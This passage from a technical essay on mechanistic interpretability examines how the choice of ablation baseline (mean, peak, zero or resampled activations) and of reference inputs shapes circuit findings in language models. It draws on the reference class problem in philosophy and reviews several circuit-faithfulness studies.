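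A cosine of 0.999 is unremarkable here, because natural pairs of activations score as high even though some of the trials express high confidence and others low confidence. The activations must share a very large component, and the cosine mostly measures it. Suppose high-confidence activations are $c + d$ and low-confidence ones are $c - d$, where $d$ is perpendicular to $c$ and 2.24% as long. The cosine between the two kinds is 0.999. Their mean is $c$, which contains no information about confidence but has a cosine of 0.9997 with both.

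The mean also passes a comparison with natural pairs too easily, because it is usually closer to the samples than they are to each other. Other distance measures share this weakness. The library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a replacement as unnatural if its Mahalanobis distance (distance from the mean in units of the natural spread) exceeds 2. In the 768-dimensional example, this rule would flag practically every natural activation but never the mean. Vowels argues that outlier tests should also look for points too close to the mean.

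Comparing the size of a change with how much activations naturally vary is more useful than comparing it with their length. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, the intervention changed activations late in the network by 5–14% of their length, but by as much as 60% of the natural spread between prompts.

Kumaran and colleagues have better evidence than the cosines. They made similar-sized changes at the next token position, and these had no comparable effect on confidence. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but not a hidden pathway that reads only the first position. They also moved activations between trials. Activations from low-confidence trials lowered the model's stated confidence, and those from high-confidence trials raised it, beyond the effect of swaps between trials with similar confidence.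 This result doesn't depend on the mean being typical, because each replacement was a natural activation from the same position.

Kumaran and colleagues also do not treat the mean as a normal state. They say it does not represent medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" would not give "mediocre". They use the mean because substituting it removes the information that distinguishes one trial from another, which is enough to test whether the model depends on that information.

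### The peak instead of the mean

If the mean is often a value that a component never takes, the component's most common value might be a better default. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose this for what they call attention neurons, the individual numbers that attention heads compute before their output matrix. They suggest that each neuron has a "default-mode" activation, which it departs from when it detects something relevant in the input. This is close to the philosophers' idea of a default value, though the paper does not draw on that literature.

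Their method, peak ablation, sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and replaces each activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin. They compared it with other baselines by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons. With half of the neurons ablated, accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Model | No ablation | Peak | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.05 | 44.54 | 42.39 | 41.77 |
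| Mistral 7B | 60.05 | 51.30 | 49.71 | 48.03 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.04 | 52.55 | 51.10 | 48.69 |
| ViT (images) | 80.32 | 47.72 | 48.65 | 48.65 |

In the paper, the peak did better than the mean in OPT and Mistral, the two models that predict the next token, but only by about two points. With 90% of the neurons ablated, its lead in those models was less than one point, and in RoBERTa the mean did better, at 10.46% against 6.37%. The small differences are not surprising, because Pochinkov and colleagues found that the activations of most attention neurons are distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, so the peak, the mean and zero nearly coincide. Resampling did much worse in most of these tests, but the replacements came from random characters, random tokens, random pixels or machine-generated text rather than from ordinary inputs.

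These results fit the idea of a default-mode activation, but they do not establish it. They measure how much replacing a neuron's activation with a constant harms the model, and the least harmful constant need not be a default. Some neurons also have activation distributions with two peaks. Pochinkov and colleagues show one in RoBERTa with both peaks away from zero. The taller peak of such a neuron may be no more of a default than the other.

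Taking the peak of each neuron's distribution separately can also produce a combination that never occurs. Suppose that on every prompt exactly one of three neurons outputs 1 and the other two output 0, with each neuron equally often the one that outputs 1. Each neuron's most common value is 0, but the three are never all 0 together. Taking medians gives the same combination, and taking means sets all three to 1/3, which also never occurs. In the 768-dimensional example, the peak of each coordinate is its mean, so peak ablation would set the vector to the same untypical centre.

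A local average is more promising. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a language model's activations as many separate regions, each with its own centre, instead of a single region around one mean. Using a regional centre could avoid averaging states as different as the two in Grant and colleagues' network. But to choose the right region, a researcher would have to look at the activation being replaced, so the ablation would no longer be total in Li and Janson's sense.

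## Which inputs define a typical activation

A mean, a peak or a regional centre summarises a component's activations on a set of inputs that the researcher has to choose. A dictionary latent that responds to Python code may average 8 on Python prompts and almost 0 on general text. Both averages are correct, and we can't determine from the argument for mean ablation which one is the latent's normal state.

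### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In an example from the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so the two frequencies support opposite predictions about him. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here would be English people with tuberculosis.

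Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the reference class problem affect theories on which a probability is a degree of belief, a logical relation or a physical tendency, although many philosophers think it affects only frequency theories. If he is right, we can't avoid the problem by defining probability some other way.

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics works badly for ablation. The narrowest class that contains a prompt is the prompt itself, and a component gives the same activation each time the network runs on that prompt. The component's mean over that class is its actual activation, so mean ablation would change nothing and every component would appear not to matter.

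We can also see the difficulty in an equation. Divide the reference inputs into classes, and let $\mu_k$ be a component's mean in class $k$ and $\mu$ its mean over all of them. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(a - \mu)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(a - \mu_k)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\mu_k - \mu)^2].$$

If later steps read the component linearly, the average squared effect of ablating it is proportional to the left side when we use one overall mean, and to the first term on the right when we use a separate mean for each class. The last term is the variation between class means, which the measured effect excludes when we use separate means. Splitting the classes further can never increase the measured effect, and enough splitting brings it to zero. Further splits help with predicting activations because each leaves less variation unexplained, but anyone ablating a component has to stop while something still varies, and needs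 a reason for stopping there.

### Healthy compared with whom?

Philosophers of medicine have argued about the same problem for decades. Christopher Boorse tried to define health by statistics alone. On his theory, a person is healthy if each part of their body contributes to survival and reproduction in the way typical for their reference class, which consists of members of their species of the same age group, sex and race. He needs these classes because, for example, a testosterone level that is normal for a man usually counts as a disease in a woman.

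Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, asks what makes these the right classes. If heavy drinkers had a class of their own, their damaged livers would be typical of it and so count as healthy. Boorse can't exclude this class because its members are ill, since he is using the classes to define illness. He describes the right classes as natural groups with a uniform functional design, but Kingma can't find a reading of this that works. If "natural" means common, short-sighted people qualify and queen bees don't. Requiring uniformity doesn't exclude genetic syndromes, which are uniform enough for doctors to recognise easily. If design is whatever the genes contain, Down's syndrome is as much a design as being male.

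Boorse could reply that "health" means normality relative to his classes. Kingma accepts this, but imagines a rival theory that also divides people by sexual orientation. That theory counts homosexuality as normal, whereas Boorse's counts it as a disease, and we can't determine from empirical facts which theory is the right account of health. The facts determine who is normal only once we have chosen the classes, and that choice already answers the disputed question.

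Boorse has also replied that the objection has no practical importance, because clinicians don't make such choices. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, offers osteoporosis as a counterexample. Doctors diagnose it in elderly patients by comparing their bones with those of young adults. Many of these patients would be normal compared with people their age, but they would still be likely to break a hip. Young adults seem a good choice of class here, and doctors choose them because of what they want to know, not because the class is natural.

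### Typical for a person, typical for a group

Experimenters who study causal judgement also have to decide what counts as a typical act. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, distinguish what is typical for a group from what is typical for a person. If 90% of the philosophy professors at a university almost never smoke during seminar breaks but one professor nearly always does, her smoking is typical for her but not for the group.

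Sytsma and colleagues tested the distinction with the story of the professor and the assistant who take the last pens. An earlier comparison had suggested that people's judgements depend on what professors and assistants usually do, but it combined two studies from different countries, including the original, which was very small. Sytsma and colleagues asked 151 people to rate how far they agreed that each character caused the problem. Changing what each group usually did in the story had no significant effect on the ratings. It also had no significant effect among another 183 people, who read versions that didn't say who was allowed to take pens.

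People were more likely to call someone a cause if that person took pens habitually, which is the opposite of what most theories of normality predict. In one version, the professor broke the rule but rarely took pens, while the assistant was allowed to take them and often did. Participants rated the assistant as more of a cause. In the last and largest study, 760 people read one of 16 versions that described both kinds of typicality, and again only personal habits mattered.

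Sytsma and colleagues explain this in terms of responsibility. A habitual jaywalker seems more to blame for an accident than someone who jaywalks once, because the habit made an accident more likely. The habits of the group shouldn't matter much, because "everybody was doing it" is a poor excuse.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Kirfel and Lagnado (2019), in *I know what you did last summer (and how often)*, showed people animations of an office where using two coffee machines on a Friday cuts the power. One worker had used a machine all week, the other only on the Friday. Participants gave the occasional user the higher causal rating, 5.52 out of 7 against 4.54. The difference shrank but did not disappear when a third worker had used the second machine from Monday to Thursday, which made its use normal for the office though not for the person (5.05 against 4.48). The difference was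 not significant when the two workers were on separate floors and had never met. Kirfel and Lagnado conclude that people care about what each worker could have known, since the occasional user had seen the other one making coffee all week. Yet in *Oops, I did it again* (2017), the same researchers had found higher ratings for people who acted as they often did.

These results show that an experimenter's description of an act as "typical" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom. We can't tell from them which way typicality affects causal judgement, and explanations based on blame or knowledge would not apply to attention heads anyway. Interpretability researchers usually use the personal standard by comparing a head with its own outputs on other inputs, rather than with the outputs of other heads in its layer. They still have to decide which of its outputs to count, much as Hart and Honoré's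 judge has to decide whether oxygen is usual in a particular building.

### Choosing the prompts

Suppose our Python latent is 8 on every Python token and 0 on all other text, and that a later logit reads it with a weight of 1. We ablate it on a Python prompt, using its mean over three different sets of inputs:

| Reference inputs | Share that is Python | Mean | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
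| General text | 1% | 0.08 | −7.92 |
| Code in several languages | 25% | 2 | −6 |
| Python code | 100% | 8 | 0 |

The latent is a strong candidate for a cause of the output when the reference class is general text, but with Python code it is part of the background, as it was in the circuit that left out the "is Python" latents. The network, the prompt and the activation are the same in every row. The first row is more useful for explaining why the network wrote an error message rather than a recipe, and the last row for explaining why it wrote an error message rather than someone's age.

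A class mean can also distort ablations on inputs outside that class. On a recipe, replacing the latent's 0 with the Python mean would add 8 to the logit. That whole change would be spoofing, since there was no signal to delete.

For a narrower task, the candidate classes are more alike, but each still leaves something different in place. These are the main options for the sentence about Mary and John:

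| Inputs averaged | What the mean keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | What nearly all text has in common | The sentence's grammar, the names and the repetition of one name |
| Task prompts | The grammar, and the fact that a name is repeated | Which names they are |
| Corrupted prompts, with no repeated name | The grammar | Which names they are, and the repetition |
| Corrupted prompts in the same template | The grammar, the shop and the apple | Which names they are, and the repetition |

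Suppose a head outputs 5 when a name is repeated and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 5 over the task prompts, which all repeat a name, and 0 over the corrupted prompts, which don't. On a task prompt, replacing the head's output with the task mean would change nothing, while replacing it with the corrupted mean would lower it by 5. The corrupted prompts are the better choice here because the network has to detect the repetition to do the task. But to choose them, a researcher needs to know that repetition matters.

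Li and Janson measured both kinds of mean on this task and found little difference overall. Averaging over corrupted prompts instead of task prompts raised the rank correlation with counterfactual ablation only from 0.825 to 0.833. This suggests that the choice matters little for most components. The difference could still be large for a few heads that detect repetition, because so few heads would barely affect a rank correlation over 156 components.

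A reasonable-looking class of inputs can keep the information that a researcher wants to remove. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* takes its means from the last tokens of grammatical sentences, leaving out the ungrammatical partner of each. If a unit gave 1 for every grammatical sentence and 0 for every ungrammatical one, its mean would be 1. Ablating the unit to that mean would change nothing on grammatical sentences and would make ungrammatical ones look grammatical. Averaging equally over both kinds of sentence would give 0.5, midway between the two values.

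### Choosing the positions

After choosing the prompts, a researcher still has to choose which tokens to average over. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge in reasoning models, says that the reference inputs should ideally match the prompt in token position and template. *Beyond Importance* (2026) averages at the token aligned with the answer. Other papers take a single mean over all positions.

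Pooling across positions can produce a mean that the component never outputs. If a component outputs 100 at the first token of a 20-token prompt and 1 at each of the others, its pooled mean is 5.95. Using a separate mean for each position would leave the outputs unchanged, at 100 and 1. In the earlier equation, the positions are the classes, and using the pooled mean includes the differences between them in the component's measured effect. That makes sense if we want to know how the network keeps track of position, but less so if we want to know how it picks a name.

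Means for each position work well when every prompt has the same length and structure. When lengths vary, they can leak information about the prompt. Suppose only one prompt in the dataset has a 21st token. The mean at position 21 is then that prompt's own activation, so the ablation there does nothing. If $n$ prompts reach a position, each contributes $1/n$ of the mean that replaces it, and with a linear readout the expected squared effect is

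$$w^2\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The ablation shows only half of the effect with two prompts and 90% with ten. Computing the means on a separate set of prompts fixes this, provided some of them are long enough.

A separate set doesn't help if prompt length correlates with the answer. In a task where every "yes" prompt has 16 tokens and every "no" prompt has 15, a head might output 1 at the last token of "yes" prompts and 0 everywhere else. Its mean is 1 at position 16, because only "yes" prompts have a 16th token, and 0 at position 15. Mean ablation at each position therefore leaves every activation unchanged, even though the model may rely on this head for every answer. Averaging over the last tokens of all prompts would instead give 0.5 if the two answers are equally common, and would remove the information.

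When prompts differ in length, ablating with a separate mean for each position is no longer total, because the values the network receives depend on prompt length. A single pooled mean keeps the ablation total, but it mixes positions where the component does different things. Li and Subramani combine the two in their mean-ablation check. They use the mean at each position over corrupted prompts, and a pooled mean for positions beyond the longest corrupted prompt. This is practical, but it still treats long prompts differently from short ones, because the baseline changes partway through a long prompt.

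### Drawing a value instead of averaging

Resample ablation avoids averaging, but we still have to choose a class of inputs to draw from. The Python latent drops to 0 in 99% of draws if we resample it from general text, and never changes if we resample it from Python code. The results differ as much as the two means did, even though every replacement is a value that the latent takes on some input.

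*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows how much the choice of reference inputs can matter. It studies how language models learn from labelled examples in a prompt, where the labels are either words such as "animal" or arbitrary symbols. The researchers test a circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with a resampled value or a mean. At first, they took resampled values from the next prompt in the dataset and means from prompts with all the different pairs of labels. They then matched the reference inputs to the prompt's set of labels. One result reversed, and the score of Qwen's circuit on symbols fell from +0.49 to −0.28, while the scores for SmolLM3 and Llama rose.

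Even with matched labels, resampling was not neutral. Half of the time, the prompt that supplies the replacement activations has the other label as its answer, so heads outside the circuit may shift the output towards the wrong label. With word labels, the circuit favoured the right answer by 0.5 to 0.9 nats less under resampling than under mean ablation. There was no such gap with symbols, apparently because the heads outside the circuit carry little evidence about which symbol is right.

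Resampled activations can also make circuits look more specialised than they are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divides a task's inputs into bands, finds a circuit for each, and tests whether circuits do better on their own band. Under resample ablation, they did in every model ($p \le 0.028$). When activations were instead replaced with their mean at each position over corrupted inputs, the advantage was not significant in any model ($p$ between 0.094 and 0.211). That alone is weak evidence that the advantage was spurious, since a small real advantage could also miss significance. But zero ablation also removed the advantage, and reversed it in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from real specialisation.

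### Settling on a class

The research question often determines the reference class, as it does for doctors who want to predict fractures. A researcher who asks why a network wrote "Traceback" rather than an age should use Python sessions in which the lookup could succeed or fail. This is a good reason to choose a class, but it weakens the argument for using the mean as a baseline. That argument was supposed to derive the comparison from a component's normal state, but here the researcher chooses the comparison first and then calls the result "normal".

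Some questions don't determine the class of inputs. "What does this head do?" contains no alternative, and even the question about "Traceback" leaves open how many of the sessions should end in an error. Half and a tenth fit that question equally well, but if a latent is 6 when there is an error and 0 otherwise, its mean is 3 when half of the sessions contain errors and 0.6 when a tenth do.

The training distribution is the closest thing a network has to Boorse's natural class, and using it would avoid these choices. Training on that text shaped the component, so it makes some sense to compare the component's activation with its activations there. A shared distribution would also make studies easier to compare and stop researchers from picking prompts that favour their circuit.

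Training data can give the field a useful convention for defining a typical activation, but it doesn't show that the convention picks out a normal state. Developers chose the training text, and could have included twice as much Python without making Python any more normal. Models also go through several stages of training. A head that emerges when a model learns to reason has one average over the original web text and another over the later reasoning problems, and it isn't obvious which is typical of it. Averaging over tokens gives long documents more weight than averaging over documents does. Such a broad class of inputs also makes the language, topic and format candidate causes of everything the model does, which is seldom what a researcher studying one task wants to know. Finally, developers often don't publish the data.

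The remaining option is to report the change relative to several classes of input. For the Python latent, a researcher would report a change of 7.92 relative to general text and none relative to Python. The researcher needs both numbers to show that the latent distinguishes Python from other text but not one Python prompt from another. Zhang and colleagues evaluate a circuit together with a patching setting, which for mean ablation includes the examples averaged. On this view, a claim about a circuit is incomplete unless it names those examples.

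Reporting results for several classes doesn't show which class is right, and there are too many to try them all. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that when we make many predictions at once, statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem, though they can't solve it for an individual case. Similar tools could find groups of prompts on which a component behaves alike, but mean ablation removes the least when the groups are those that best predict the component's activation. Agreement between classes is useful evidence only if the classes differ in ways that might matter. For example, a latent that has no effect relative to three different sets of Python prompts could still be what the network uses to identify its input as Python.

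## How far findings change with the baseline

Changing the reference prompts can move a latent's mean from 8 to almost 0. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real findings change when a researcher swaps only the baseline.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested this on circuits that other researchers had published. They ablated everything outside a circuit and measured how much of the network's performance remained. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, they measured performance as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. The original study had mean-ablated heads and reported that the circuit kept 87% of this gap. Resampling the heads instead gave systematically lower scores.

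The results also depended on what was ablated. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the median score under mean ablation rose well above 100%, meaning the isolated circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full network's did. The difference between mean and resample ablation was then no longer statistically significant.

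Scores also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the mean. An average over a few prompts still carries traces of their particular names, which is probably the reason. With a linear readout, if we average a component over $n$ prompts drawn separately from the one we are testing, the expected squared effect of the ablation is

$$w^2\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

A mean over one prompt gives $2w^2\sigma^2$, the same as resampling. A mean over four prompts gives $1.25w^2\sigma^2$, and a mean over a very large sample gives $w^2\sigma^2$. Using the mean of a few prompts therefore falls between resample and mean ablation.

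### A score of zero

The largest change was in a circuit that Pythia 2.8B, a language model, uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with their mean values (mean ablation), the model often still ranked the correct sport first. When they instead used activations from a prompt about another athlete, accuracy fell to 0%.

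Guessing would have scored 33%, and mean-ablating the whole model scored about that. A score of 0% means that something was pushing the model away from the right answer. The replacement activations always came from an athlete who played a different sport, so they carried evidence for a wrong answer. (Miller and colleagues call this resample ablation, but the pairing makes it closer to what we have called counterfactual ablation.) If they had drawn the other athlete at random from three equally common sports, a model that followed the replacement would have been right a third of the time.

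The 0% result shows that a circuit's score can depend on whether the rest of the network is uninformative or misleading. It doesn't refute the original work, which was meant to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

Miller and colleagues also used a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which the network needs for the division. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the connection.

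An earlier study had tested three automatic search methods on this network and concluded that they missed part of the true circuit. But the study had defined the true circuit by zero ablation, while the methods used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues also defined the circuit by resampling and made all three methods ablate connections, each method recovered it perfectly.

### One head and one latent

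A forum post from May 2026 reports a sharper reversal. Its author trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a latent that fires when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find which head drives it, the author ablated the heads of that layer one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences containing a repeated token. These are the changes in the latent's activation:

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
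|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation alone, head 3 appears to drive the latent in a simple circuit, and the author had half-drafted a write-up saying so. Under mean ablation, no head lowers the latent, and the largest change comes from head 2, which had seemed irrelevant. The baselines sometimes agree. Ablating head 6 lowered a different latent, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both.

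This is weak evidence about networks in general, because it comes from one author's experiments on one layer of one model, with no resample test, and the author warns against relying on the exact effect sizes. It is still a useful example of how a finding can depend entirely on one unexamined choice.

### Conclusions that held

In a much larger comparison, covering five models and six tasks, Li and Subramani found little change when they switched from zero ablation to mean ablation. They studied whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, and specific, meaning that removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit. They ran the specificity test with both kinds of ablation on the same circuits. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, while circuits made of neurons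 were specific but not consistent.

This table shows averages for circuits found by two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Necessity is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of similar parts, divided by the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy the model loses on a task, in percentage points, from ablating that task's own circuit than from ablating another task's.

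| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The conclusions about necessity and specificity held. For heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97. Some individual results changed a good deal. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the specificity gap for EAP-IG neurons rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points. But no change was nearly large enough to eliminate the difference between neurons and larger components.

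The design probably helped, because both measures subtract the damage from a comparison ablation. If zeroing any large set of parts does general harm, much of that harm cancels out. The percentages in the Gemma experiment included no such comparison.

The check is also limited because Li and Subramani changed the baseline only when they tested the circuits. They used matched prompts throughout the search for the circuits and for the finding about consistency, which involves no ablation. They did not test resample ablation either. This gap matters because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits looked specialised under resampling but not under zero or mean ablation.

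### Larger circuits or smaller ones

The baseline matters more when researchers use it to find the circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues worked backwards through GPT-2 small and removed each component whose ablation changed the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger circuit than mean ablation. It was also less reliable, since repeated runs could produce circuits of different sizes and accuracies.

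The size comparison is a little unfair to zero ablation. The reduced acronym model was counted as having only two attention heads, but it still added the average outputs of the other 142, which zero ablation would have replaced with zeros.

The evidence on circuit size is mixed in weight-sparse transformers, whose weights are mostly zero. Using mean ablation, Gao and colleagues found that circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same prediction error. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with small two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held, but zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, the opposite of what García-Carrasco and colleagues saw in GPT-2. A commenter on the post replied that mean ablation had generally given smaller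 circuits in their own experiments.

Drori switched to zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, then found several signs that these circuits did not describe what the model was doing:

- The search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar score on the real task of choosing "he" or "she".
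- In one circuit, a head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, while in the full model it attended strongly to the name.
- Some nodes had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One detected questions only after the rest of the model had been cut away.
- On sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", many circuits gave the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. This works only when the two names differ in gender. The full model was right 81% of the time even when they did not.

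Drori also found that removing nodes can make a circuit look better than it is. Just before the output, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the circuit contributes 1 to the right answer in a stream of length 10. Rescaling the stream to length 1 reduces that contribution to 0.1. If the ablation shrinks the stream to length 2 but leaves the circuit's contribution unchanged, the contribution after rescaling is 0.5. When Drori kept the rescaling as it was in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same error. Zeroing nodes will often shrink the stream more than setting them to their means, which might be part of why zero ablation gave smaller circuits.

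These results are evidence against the search method, but they don't directly refute Gao and colleagues' circuits, which came from mean ablation. Drori says that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes just to choose a pronoun. Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing. Another commenter on Drori's post doubts that either baseline is safe, because a search over a large network can choose ablations whose errors happen to cancel. The commenter suggests letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit has to work under the worst choice.

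A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a far larger share of nonzero weights have simple explanations in sparse models, including Drori's, than in ordinary ones. This supports weight-sparse training, which Drori had not disputed, but doesn't show which baseline yields the right circuit.

The best evidence on either side compares a circuit's behaviour with the intact model's on new prompts, so it doesn't depend on a baseline. In Drori's test with two names of the same gender, the circuits often failed. Gao and colleagues had more success with their circuit for closing nested lists in Python, which averages a signal about open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and the intact model made this mistake.

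### A different question or a broken network

Miller and colleagues conclude from such disagreements that "the ablation partly determines the task". They recommend zero ablation if we want the Mary-and-John circuit to include whatever makes the network produce a name at all, and mean ablation if we take it for granted that a name comes next and want to know how the network picks the right one. On this view, the results don't conflict, because they concern different questions.

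In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that a mean over general web text would also remove the information that a name comes next, and the person who replied agreed. So the question about names requires a baseline that lacks this information, and zero is only one of several that might work.

The compiled network clearly supports this view. We know that the disputed connection carries positions and that the program uses them, so both circuits are correct answers to slightly different questions. The sports circuit also fits this view, since the difference between 33% and 0% follows from the information about the athlete in the replacement activations.

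García-Carrasco and colleagues, like the Gemma post, instead attribute the damage to the unusual states that zero ablation causes. If this is right, we can learn little from the damage about what the component normally contributes.

A component's scores under zero and mean ablation can't decide between these explanations. Suppose a component's output $a$ is always between 4 and 6, with a mean of 5, and consider two possible networks:

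| What the component does | Logit for "John" | Logit for "Mary" | Answer when $a=5$ | Answer when $a=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports "John" | $a + 1$ | 4 | John | Mary |
| Keeps a stray unit quiet | 6 | $4 + \max(0, 3 - a)$ | John | Mary |

Mean ablation changes neither answer. Zero ablation changes both, but for different reasons. In the top row it removes support that the network used on every prompt, and in the bottom row it activates a unit that is inactive on every ordinary prompt.

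We can tell the networks apart by zeroing the component again while holding that unit at zero. The answer returns to "John" in the bottom row, and the top row has no such unit. In a real network, a researcher could find all the neurons that zero ablation activates but that stay inactive on a broad sample of ordinary text, and hold them inactive. If performance recovers, zero ablation had done its damage mainly by activating those neurons; otherwise, the network more likely depended on something the component supplies. The test would miss damage from ordinary neurons that are active in an unusual combination, so a failure to recover would be weaker evidence than a recovery.

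A check that takes less work would be to move the component's output away from its mean in random directions, each time by the distance between the mean and zero. If most of these changes do as much harm as zeroing, the network is simply sensitive to large disturbances. If zeroing does far more harm, the choice of zero itself matters.

None of these studies ran either test, but the Gemma case would be a good place to start. The latent reads the residual stream at the end of the same layer as the head, so little besides some rescaling and one MLP block separates them. A researcher could calculate how much of the 57% drop comes directly from losing the head's average output. If nearly all of it does, the head was supplying a steady part of the latent's activation, and both results in the table would be right.

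### Typical or merely close

García-Carrasco and colleagues explain the success of mean ablation by saying that the mean is more likely to keep later components in familiar states, which is close to an argument from normality. But the mean also tends to be closer to a component's actual outputs than other replacements are, and this could also explain the success. To separate the two explanations, we need a replacement that is typical but further from the actual outputs.

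Resampling helps test whether mean ablation preserves performance because the mean is typical or because it disturbs the network less. Each resampled replacement is an output the component really gives on some prompt, but with a linear readout it disturbs the network twice as much as the mean does. If typicality were the explanation, resampling should do about as well as mean ablation, but in Miller and colleagues' tests it generally did worse. Sample size gives similar evidence. As a mean includes more prompts, it becomes less like the output on any one of them, yet the circuit's score goes up. Li and Janson go further and choose whichever constant does the least damage, whether or not it is typical.

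Someone who thinks normality matters could reply that the whole state should be normal, as in Halpern and Hitchcock's theory. Resampling everything outside a circuit combines activations from two prompts, and the combination may be very unusual even if each part is ordinary. This is a fair objection to using resampling as the test, but it doesn't support using the mean instead, because a network with most of its components frozen at their averages is also in a state that no prompt produces.

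Preserving performance isn't enough reason to prefer a baseline either. Drori's training made most activations in the residual stream exactly zero, so zero was the usual value for many nodes there. Zero ablation also gave the smallest circuits for a given error, but those circuits often failed when both names had the same gender.
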